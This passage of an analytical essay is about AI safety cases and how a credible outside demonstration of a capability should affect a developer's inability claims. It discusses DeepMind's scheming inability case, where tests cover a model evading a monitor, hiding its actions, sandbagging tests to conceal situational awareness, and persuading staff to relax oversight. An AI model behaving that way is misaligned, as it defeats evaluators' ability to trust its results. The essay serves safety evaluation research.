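A success with better scaffolding is more damaging because it contradicts the claim about elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say the effort testers should put into elicitation depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep revising the prompts, scaffolding and training until the model no longer fails for incidental reasons and further work brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough if the risk model covers only unsophisticated attackers. In that case, a success by professionals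 with private tools doesn't contradict the claim unless they publish the tools. Developers can also set the score threshold low enough to leave a margin for techniques they haven't seen. A success with new scaffolding then contradicts the safety case only if the improvement is larger than the margin.

A model that fails the proxy tasks but then breaks into a realistic network disproves the claim that failing those tasks rules out the risk. Goemans and colleagues anticipate two ways this can happen. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the model can do when it combines its skills.

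A developer can calculate how much one demonstrated capability weakens its other safety claims. Suppose the developer also tested whether its model can write malware that spreads by itself, using the same scaffolding and budget. The model failed 100 times, and the odds that it has this capability fell from 1:4 to 1:20, as they did for the network attack. The outside group then succeeds at the network attack with a larger budget. If the small budget would also have prevented success at the malware task, those 100 failures are almost no evidence that the model can't do it. The odds return to about 1:4, and the probability that the model can write the malware rises from 5% to 20%, although nobody has seen it do so. If there is only an even chance that the small budget would have prevented success at the malware task, the probability rises to 13%.

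The template also requires evidence that the developer will revise the safety case if monitoring reveals new attacks and can quickly take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives not to withdraw a model as a defeater for this part too.

### Rebutting and undercutting

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, contrasts evidence that contradicts a claim with evidence too weak to justify the confidence the claim requires. The outside group's success rebuts the claim that the model can't complete the network attack. It also shows that the developer's budget was too small, which undercuts the claim that the model can't write malware.

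An undercutting defeater removes what the evidence contributed, so it moves the odds back towards where they were before testing. For the malware claim, it can raise them to 1 to 4 at most. A rebutting defeater can raise the odds further. In the running example, the odds of the network attack are 1 to 20, and a report with an α of 0.01 raises them to 3 to 2, which is above 1 to 4.

Some safety engineers distinguish a third kind of defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undermining" for a defeater that casts doubt on the reliability of the evidence, and reserves "undercutting" for one that casts doubt on the step from evidence to claim. For example, finding that the logs of the developer's 100 runs were corrupt would undermine its case, while finding that the budget was too small would undercut it even if the logs were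 accurate.

A defeater can itself be defeated. For example, the developer might try to undermine the outside group's report by replying that somebody steered the model at a decisive step. If the logs then show that nobody did, the reply fails and the model's success counts against the claim again. Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases, has symbols for challenging part of an argument and for marking a challenge as defeated, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends drawing undercutting defeaters in the diagram, because engineers often deal with such doubts without writing them down.

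A defeater is easy to dismiss, so the reason for dismissing it matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that whoever dismisses one should record that reason and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can audit the decision and reopen it if an assumption no longer holds. A developer that dismissed the success because it took 40 million tokens would have to record its assumption that attackers won't spend that much. If the price of tokens fell, a reviewer would know which decision to revisit.

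### How doubt adds up

Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats each claim as either substantiated, and therefore certainly true, or unsubstantiated. The template can't show the difference between a claim with a 5% chance of being false and one with a 20% chance. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a small part of the same template. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer needs to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952. Adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives nearly the same answer, a total doubt of 4.9%. Barrett and colleagues thought such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events, and expected a full safety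 case to be harder still.

In the running example, the odds in favour of the developer's claim about the network attack were 20 to 1 before the report, or 95.2% confidence. That claim alone would use up the whole allowance of doubt. With six other components at 99.3% each, confidence in the conclusion would be 91% before the report and about 38% after a report with an α of 0.01. The six sound components can't make up for the weak one because the argument needs all seven.

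These figures assume that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that the claim would still have support if one failed.

### When only one of two abilities has to be missing

The premise of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. If the model does need both, the developer only has to show that it lacks one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats behind this premise: the model might sabotage code, sabotage research, or steer the company towards bad decisions.

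Suppose that tests have brought the odds of stealth and of situational awareness each down to 1 to 20, and that the two abilities are independent. The probability that the model has both is then about 0.2%. If an outside group credibly demonstrates stealth, the claim that the model lacks stealth is false, but the conclusion that it doesn't have both abilities still stands because it may lack situational awareness. The probability that it has both is now 21 times higher, at 4.8%, because it equals the probability that it has situational awareness.

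Even this assumes that the success does not weaken the evidence on situational awareness. If the group used better scaffolding than the developer, the developer's scaffolding may have been too weak on the awareness tests as well, in which case the 4.8% would rise towards 20%. A model that is good at concealment, and that understands its situation well enough to recognise a test, could also hide that understanding by failing on purpose. Evidence of stealth is therefore a reason to trust the model's failures on the awareness tests less.

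If a model passes a few tests of both situational awareness and stealth, a safety case may still be right to conclude that it falls below the relevant capability level. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and that it did not reach that level. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported further gains for the next version but considered it too inconsistent to qualify. So Google is claiming that the model lacks reliable abilities in these areas, which is compatible with it passing some challenges.

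There is some reason to ask for consistency here, because a scheming model that someone catches may not get another chance, whereas a criminal who fails to break into a network can often try again. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and if staff dismiss most failed attempts as ordinary mistakes, even an inconsistent model could eventually succeed. When Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory, it had no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk to accept.

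By April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. If a model reaches no tracked level, Google deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches this one, Google must judge that the model's weights are adequately secured. For external releases and high-risk internal use, Google must also judge either that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. If a model were shown to have both abilities, Google could therefore no longer argue inability, but it could still release the model by arguing for control or trustworthiness.

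### The external review

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the DeepMind case and published their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research.

The reviewers objected to the either-or structure itself. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if its instructions or the files it can read contained the information it needed. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore wanted the developer to argue that the model lacks both abilities. One credible demonstration of either ability would then refute the argument. The same test results would also provide much less assurance, because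 with odds of 1 to 20 for each ability, the probability that the model has at least one is 9.3%, compared with 0.2% for having both.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth at all. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe damage, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

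Both accidents show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, which makes DeepMind's premise hard to accept without more evidence. Because neither was deliberate, they don't show that someone trying to cause harm could have done it without concealment. They count most heavily against the case's top-level claim, which is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned" and doesn't mention scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, later reused the case as a component in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, but they withdrew the original's premise about oversight. When companies build on a developer's safety case, a defeater for it also affects theirs.

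The reviewers graded the test results in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For each ability, they found moderate confirmation that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour DeepMind's tests measure, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the ability that would matter in deployment.

The main problem with the situational awareness tests was that 9 of the 11 check nearly the same thing, namely whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation might also fail because it handles its tools badly or gives up. Most of the tests last a single session, so they can't detect awareness that builds up in a model with long-term memory.

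For stealth, the reviewers found two of the five tests informative. One requires the model to hide evidence of its actions, and the other to get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. They considered a test of long-term strategic rule-breaking less useful, since a model could also fail it by planning badly. They thought the remaining two, including one on swaying people's decisions, were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Most of the tests also examined the model without the tools, permissions and other software it would have in use.

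In the earlier calculation, weak confirmation means that F is not much above 1. The failures then barely change the odds, so weaker evidence can outweigh them. If F is 1, O is 1 to 4 and d is 0.3, a report makes capability more likely than not if its false-positive probability is below 7.5%.

The reviewers weighed the evidence in terms of likelihood ratios but gave three reasons for not publishing such numbers. The probabilities would be highly subjective. The tests overlap, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice. And the main disagreements were about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to real use, which more precise arithmetic wouldn't settle. The reviewers found that working through the comparison made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

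Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk in their safety case template, because linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. Barrett and colleagues tried to make risk estimates reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. That may make it easier to see where a number came from, but language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the number is right.

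These objections apply equally to the calculation for the network attack. Nobody measured the starting odds of 1 to 4 or the probability of 0.3. A decision-maker can allow for this by using ranges. Suppose reasonable people put the odds before testing between 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, think the failures reduce those odds by a factor of 2 to 5, and put d between 0.1 and 0.5.

| False-positive probability of the report | Lowest probability that the model is capable | Highest probability |
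|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 69% | 99.6% |

If the report's false-positive probability is one in ten, people with different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions, but if it is one in a thousand, they all conclude that the model is probably capable. Checking the report further would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than arguing about the starting odds.

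## Whether one credible success should settle the matter

Checking a reported success can take weeks, and thousands of people may be using the model in the meantime. Before the check is finished, someone has to decide whether the developer may keep relying on its claim that the model cannot complete the network attack, and whether people may keep using the model.

The two questions can have different answers. A developer might accept that its claim is false but keep the model available, if it can argue that safeguards would stop an attacker. It might also think the report is probably a mistake but withdraw the model for a week anyway, because a week of lost sales matters less than a break-in at a power company. In British defence procurement, different people answer the two questions. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the contractor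 supplies the safety case, but only an "accountable person", someone with authority over safety decisions, can judge whether the risk is tolerable. Goemans and colleagues also leave the acceptable level of risk out of their safety case template, because it depends on a system's benefits and is a question of values.

There are three main positions on how a credible success affects the claim itself. It might refute the claim regardless of earlier results, count as one piece of evidence among others, or suspend the claim until someone explains the report away.

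### Treating the success as a refutation

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a success conclusively establishes a capability. If a model has completed the attack, its earlier failures don't show that it can't. A practical argument also supports this view. The failures usually come from the developer's own tests, and the developer wants to keep selling its model. If enough failures could outweigh a success, a developer could defend almost any claim by repeating an easy test a few thousand times.

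Self-driving vehicle engineers have a formal version of this rule. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of the American safety standard UL 4600, promoted safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its cars leave cyclists at least a metre of space, and count how often they pass closer than that.

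But a claim can be false while its indicator still holds, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains. The cars' sensors might miss the closest passes, just as a developer's tests might fail to reveal what a model can do.

With a threshold, engineers also have to decide in advance how much counter-evidence would make them reject a claim. If the claim is that a model cannot complete the attack, the natural threshold is zero successes, so one confirmed success is enough to reject it. The threshold would be a rate for the claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing a success can always set it high enough to keep the claim.

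This position has a weakness, because a report can pass every check and still be wrong. When earlier evidence that a model lacks the capability is very strong, as it was for GPT-2, an undetected mistake may be a more likely explanation than a real capability. Someone who treats every credible success as decisive can use that earlier evidence only to deny that the report is credible. The dispute is then about what counts as credible, and the developer has a reason to keep asking for more checks.

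Even an undisputed success doesn't settle whether a developer should withdraw the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that security measures must at least guard against the capabilities a model has demonstrated, and should go further because the demonstration is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer with good enough safeguards might meet that requirement without withdrawing the model.

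### Weighing the success with the failures

Kaur's likelihood ratios give failures and successes different weights as evidence, and the six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also weighted them differently. An advantage of this approach is that it accounts for the quality of both results. A hundred failures should count for more if a positive control regularly passes the test than if nobody has ever passed it. Likewise, a reported success with a one in a thousand chance of being mistaken should count for more than one with a one in ten chance.

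*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses safety performance indicators to update confidence by degrees while a system is in use. In a safety case without numbers, an indicator can only refute its claim or leave it unchanged. A year without a violation ought to increase confidence, but engineers can acknowledge it only indirectly, through periodic reviews. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%, so that both good and bad results can shift the opinion.

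Graded updating gives absurd results if someone applies it to the wrong kind of claim. A common formula in subjective logic turns r observations in favour of a claim and s against it into an opinion:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With 100 failed runs in favour of the developer's claim and one success against it, belief is 97%, disbelief 1% and uncertainty 2%. That is a sensible opinion about whether the next run will fail, but it makes no sense as an opinion about whether the model can complete the attack at all, because one genuine success would settle that question. To weigh the evidence for an absolute claim, we have to estimate the chance that the report of a success is wrong, not count the runs on each side.

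A regulator would also find it hard to enforce a rule that required weighing the success against the negative results. Under the range of assumptions in the previous section, the probability that the model is capable, given a report with a 1% false-positive probability, could be anywhere from 18% to 96%. The developer would argue for assumptions near the low end, and it knows more about its own tests than anyone who might dispute them. The argument could last for months while the model stayed in use.

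### Suspending the claim

Under the third option, nobody has to settle the probability at once or assert that the model can complete the attack. Once a report passes an initial check, the developer may not rely on its own claim again until it shows how the report went wrong. It is reasonable to make the developer explain this because it has the model, the staff and the records of its own tests.

Assurance 2.0, the method that the external reviewers of DeepMind's scheming inability safety case used, leads to a similar answer. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A credible report of a success raises such a doubt until someone answers it. Until then, a developer who accepted this standard couldn't treat its inability claim as established, however many times it had recorded the model failing.

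Cârlan and colleagues proposed automating part of this process in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Their system would link the claims in an AI safety case to safety performance indicators. When an indicator crossed its threshold, the software could show which parts of the argument need revision. They demonstrated the idea on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. In the hypothetical case, a success with a larger budget could trigger a review of the malware claim too, if the developer had recorded that both claims depend on the same budget. The system would help keep a safety case up to date, but it wouldn't establish that the original argument was sound.

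Suspension lets anyone who can produce a plausible report, including a competitor, take away a developer's claim. The claim could also stay suspended forever if the report is impossible to confirm or refute, for instance because the developer has retired the version of the model that the group tested.

Clear terms would limit both problems. A report might have to include the full log, the version of the model and the number of attempts before it could suspend anything. The terms should also specify what counts as an explanation. A hint from a tester or a fault in the scoring program would count, because either could have produced a false success. More failures usually wouldn't count. If the model succeeds in 1% of runs with the outside group's set-up, a developer that copied the set-up exactly would still see 200 failures in a row 13% of the time. Even 2,000 more failures with the developer's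 own set-up might show nothing about how the model performs with the group's.

Suspension and weighing give different results when a report is credible but probably wrong. In the previous section's example of very reliable negative tests, a report with a 1% false-positive probability left only a 0.7% chance that the model was capable, but a suspension rule would still suspend the claim. Suspending it seems acceptable if the check takes a week and the model can stay in use with extra safeguards, but not if the check takes a year and the model has to be withdrawn.

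### Rules on counter-evidence

The British defence standard Def Stan 00-056 defines counter-evidence as evidence with "the potential to refute specific safety claims". Under the 2023 issue, contractors must do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence. They must also identify the most effective methods of showing that a system meets its safety requirements, or that it doesn't. An AI developer under the same duty couldn't satisfy it with a test that had no realistic chance of recording a success. A positive control would be a good way to show that the test was adequate.

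A contractor that finds counter-evidence must make it accessible to readers of its safety case report. If the evidence for safety falls short, the contractor must use the report to justify operating the system anyway and explain how to reduce the remaining risk. Once the system is in service, the contractor must review the safety case against what happens, decide what action is needed and tell the people concerned. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that an accident in service may mean the earlier engineering work was inadequate. Similarly, an outside group's success may be a reason to doubt a developer's other tests.

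The defence standard requires contractors to take counter-evidence seriously but doesn't treat every item as a refutation. Autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so contractors must work out whether surprising behaviour is unsafe. UL 4600 is stricter, because crossing an indicator's threshold falsifies the claim. But that rule works only if someone chose the right measurement beforehand, whereas the defence standard also covers counter-evidence that nobody planned to measure.

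The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to developers of the most capable models who choose to sign it. Signatories submit a report on each model, including a justification for accepting its systemic risks. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower bar than proof, so a credible account of one success could require an update before anyone had reproduced the result. The developer makes the first judgement about whether it has such grounds. The duty covers only revising the report, and restricting or withdrawing the model is a separate decision under the Code.

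Signatories also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly asked for a part of the argument to explain what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. They were particularly concerned because the case relied on the model having poor situational awareness. Better situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so developers are working to remove that limitation.

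For the network attack, the developer might have written that its claim would no longer hold if anyone completed the attack without human help for less than $1,000 of computing. After the outside group's report, the only questions would be whether the success was real and what it cost. The developer couldn't reply that it had meant a different budget.

### A precedent from workplace cancer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) faced a similar problem when deciding which workplace substances might cause cancer. One study might find more cancer among exposed workers or animals, while several others found no difference. In January 1980, OSHA published a policy that set out in advance how it would treat such conflicts.

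*General provisions for the use of human and animal data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) treats positive results in one or more studies on humans, or on other mammals, as enough to infer that a substance is a cancer hazard. OSHA will generally rely on these results even if other human studies were negative. A negative human study counts only if it meets the three conditions in OSHA's *Criteria for consideration of arguments on certain issues*. The table lists these conditions with possible equivalents for AI tests.

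| Condition for a negative human study | Possible equivalent for a negative AI test | Would the developer's 100 runs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years' exposure, and 30 years' observation from first exposure | A budget at least as large as the reported success needed | No, if the runs stopped at 10 million tokens and the success took 40 million |
| Documented reasons for predicting where in the body cancer would appear | Documented reasons for expecting the capability to show up in the chosen tasks | Yes, for attacks on similar networks, if the developer wrote its reasons down |
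| Enough people to detect a 50% increase in cancer | Enough runs to detect a stated success rate | Yes for a rate of 3%, but not for 1% |

The condition on time is there because cancers can take decades to develop. A study that follows workers for five years may find nothing even if the substance will eventually kill many of them, and adding more workers wouldn't help much. Similarly, an AI test with too small a budget may miss a dangerous capability, and repeating it with the same budget wouldn't help much.

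The condition on numbers can also be hard to meet. Suppose that 1% of people would develop a cancer without any exposure. In a study of 200 workers, we would expect two cases if the substance is harmless and three if it raises the risk by half, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that the substance is safe. With 3,000 workers, the expected numbers would be 30 and 45, and the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. If the cancer affected only 0.1% of people, the study would need about 30,000 workers to have the same chance.

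If a substance causes cancer in one animal species, OSHA relies on that result even if studies in other species were negative. But if positive and negative results come from the same species, it evaluates the negative ones too. By analogy, failures with the developer's scaffolding wouldn't count against a success with the outside group's scaffolding, but failures with the outside group's own scaffolding would.

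The policy also specifies how to challenge a positive result. Someone might argue that a chemical gave rats cancer only because the dose was so high. OSHA will consider this argument only if documented evidence shows that the high dose produced a substance in the rats that lower doses don't, that this substance caused the cancer, and that people exposed to low doses don't produce it. Similarly, a developer who objects that the outside group used unrealistic scaffolding could have to show what the scaffolding supplied and why attackers couldn't obtain it.

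A positive result under this policy shows that a hazard exists, but not how large it is or what employers must do about it. In July 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about benzene that OSHA had to consider whether a risk was significant before setting a standard for a carcinogen. OSHA (1981) deleted parts of its policy to comply, and accepted that it must consider all relevant evidence. It kept the conditions for negative studies and still lists them among its regulations.

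The comparison has limits. No study of a newly introduced chemical can cover twenty years of exposure, so the policy deliberately accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a carcinogen. AI developers, by contrast, can rerun an inadequate test within days. But OSHA knew from long experience how slowly cancers develop, whereas nobody knows what budget a model would need for an attack that no model has completed. A regulator who copied the policy would therefore have to keep raising the required budget as models and scaffolding improved.

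### Acting without a demonstrated success

AI companies have sometimes added safeguards against a dangerous capability before anyone had shown that a model had it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" standard (ASL-3). This standard makes the model's weights harder to steal and includes measures to stop people using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined that the model had reached the capability threshold for these safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

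Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI took this step as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice such help.

Both companies released their systems with extra safeguards as a precaution, though neither conceded that its system had the dangerous capability.

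These decisions shift the burden of proof from critics to the company. If a company adds safeguards only when someone demonstrates a capability, critics have to find a success. If it adds them whenever it can't rule the capability out, it needs good evidence that the model lacks the capability before it can leave them out. The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. In the hypothetical case, the developer had recorded no successes after 100 runs, but there was still about a 5% probability that its model could complete the attack. A company that waits for a demonstration would add no safeguards, while one that wants the probability below 1% would add them.

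Acting early makes sense if Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act, but that a model's failures don't show it is safe to wait. A demonstrated success may come well after the model first became dangerous.

Treating a model as capable also changes what a later success would mean, because the company's safety case then rests on safeguards. If an outside group shows that a version without safeguards can complete the dangerous task, that confirms what the company had already assumed. A success that gets past the safeguards on the released model would damage the safety case.

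In their 2025 announcements, the companies didn't say how unlikely a capability had to be before they would consider it ruled out. Each company judged its own model, so the change in the burden of proof depends on how demanding the company chooses to be. A company may also be more willing to be cautious at levels that require extra filters than at levels that could halt development. For the burden of proof to be real, someone outside the company would have to decide whether the evidence that its model lacks a capability was good enough.

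### What false alarms cost

It's hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution was necessary. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from the leading models of mid-2025, but it couldn't rule out that the models doubled the novices' success rate. So we can't tell from it whether the biology safeguards were premature.

Filters are a less disruptive precaution than withdrawing a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an early version of Anthropic's filters, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On a service that handles a million requests a day, the added refusals would number 3,800 a day, and some would affect biologists with legitimate questions. Withdrawing a model would take it away from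 every user, including security teams who rely on it to find flaws before criminals do.

The number of false alarms a suspension rule would cause depends on how common the capability is. Suppose developers make 1,000 inability claims and, as in the previous section, credible reports emerge for 30% of models that have the capability and 1% of models that don't.

| Share of models that have the capability | Expected true reports | Expected false reports | Share of reports that are false |
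|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 23% |
| 1% | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 10 | 97% |

If the capability is rare, most suspensions will be mistakes, but suspending a model after every credible report may still be worthwhile. When 1% of models are capable, there are about 3.3 false alarms for each true one, so the policy is justified if leaving a capable model in use is more than 3.3 times as bad as suspending a harmless one. When 0.1% are capable, leaving one in use has to be more than 33 times as bad. Kaur's regulator, who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, would accept the false alarms in both cases.

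This assumes that suspending the model prevents the harm, but it can't once the developer has published the weights. Suspending the inability claim would then do little more than warn others, so a safety case for such a model has to anticipate more before release, as Goemans and colleagues point out.

A developer that still controls its model has options between leaving it alone and withdrawing it. The British standard requires a contractor who operates a service to act immediately, where necessary and with the accountable person's agreement, to manage a risk until there is a longer-term solution. An AI developer could lower the token limit for new accounts, block the kind of scaffolding that the outside group used, or offer hacking assistance only to verified security professionals. These measures do less harm than withdrawal if the alarm is false, so it is reasonable to take them on weaker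 evidence.

A strict rule could also discourage the testing it depends on. Developers who expect to lose an inability claim after every credible success have a reason to give outsiders less access to their models. If less access reduced the chance of detecting a capable model from 30% to 10%, the expected number of true reports in the middle row would fall from three to one. The other two capable models would stay in use with their inability claims intact. A regulator who adopts the rule would therefore need to guarantee outside testers enough access to find a success.
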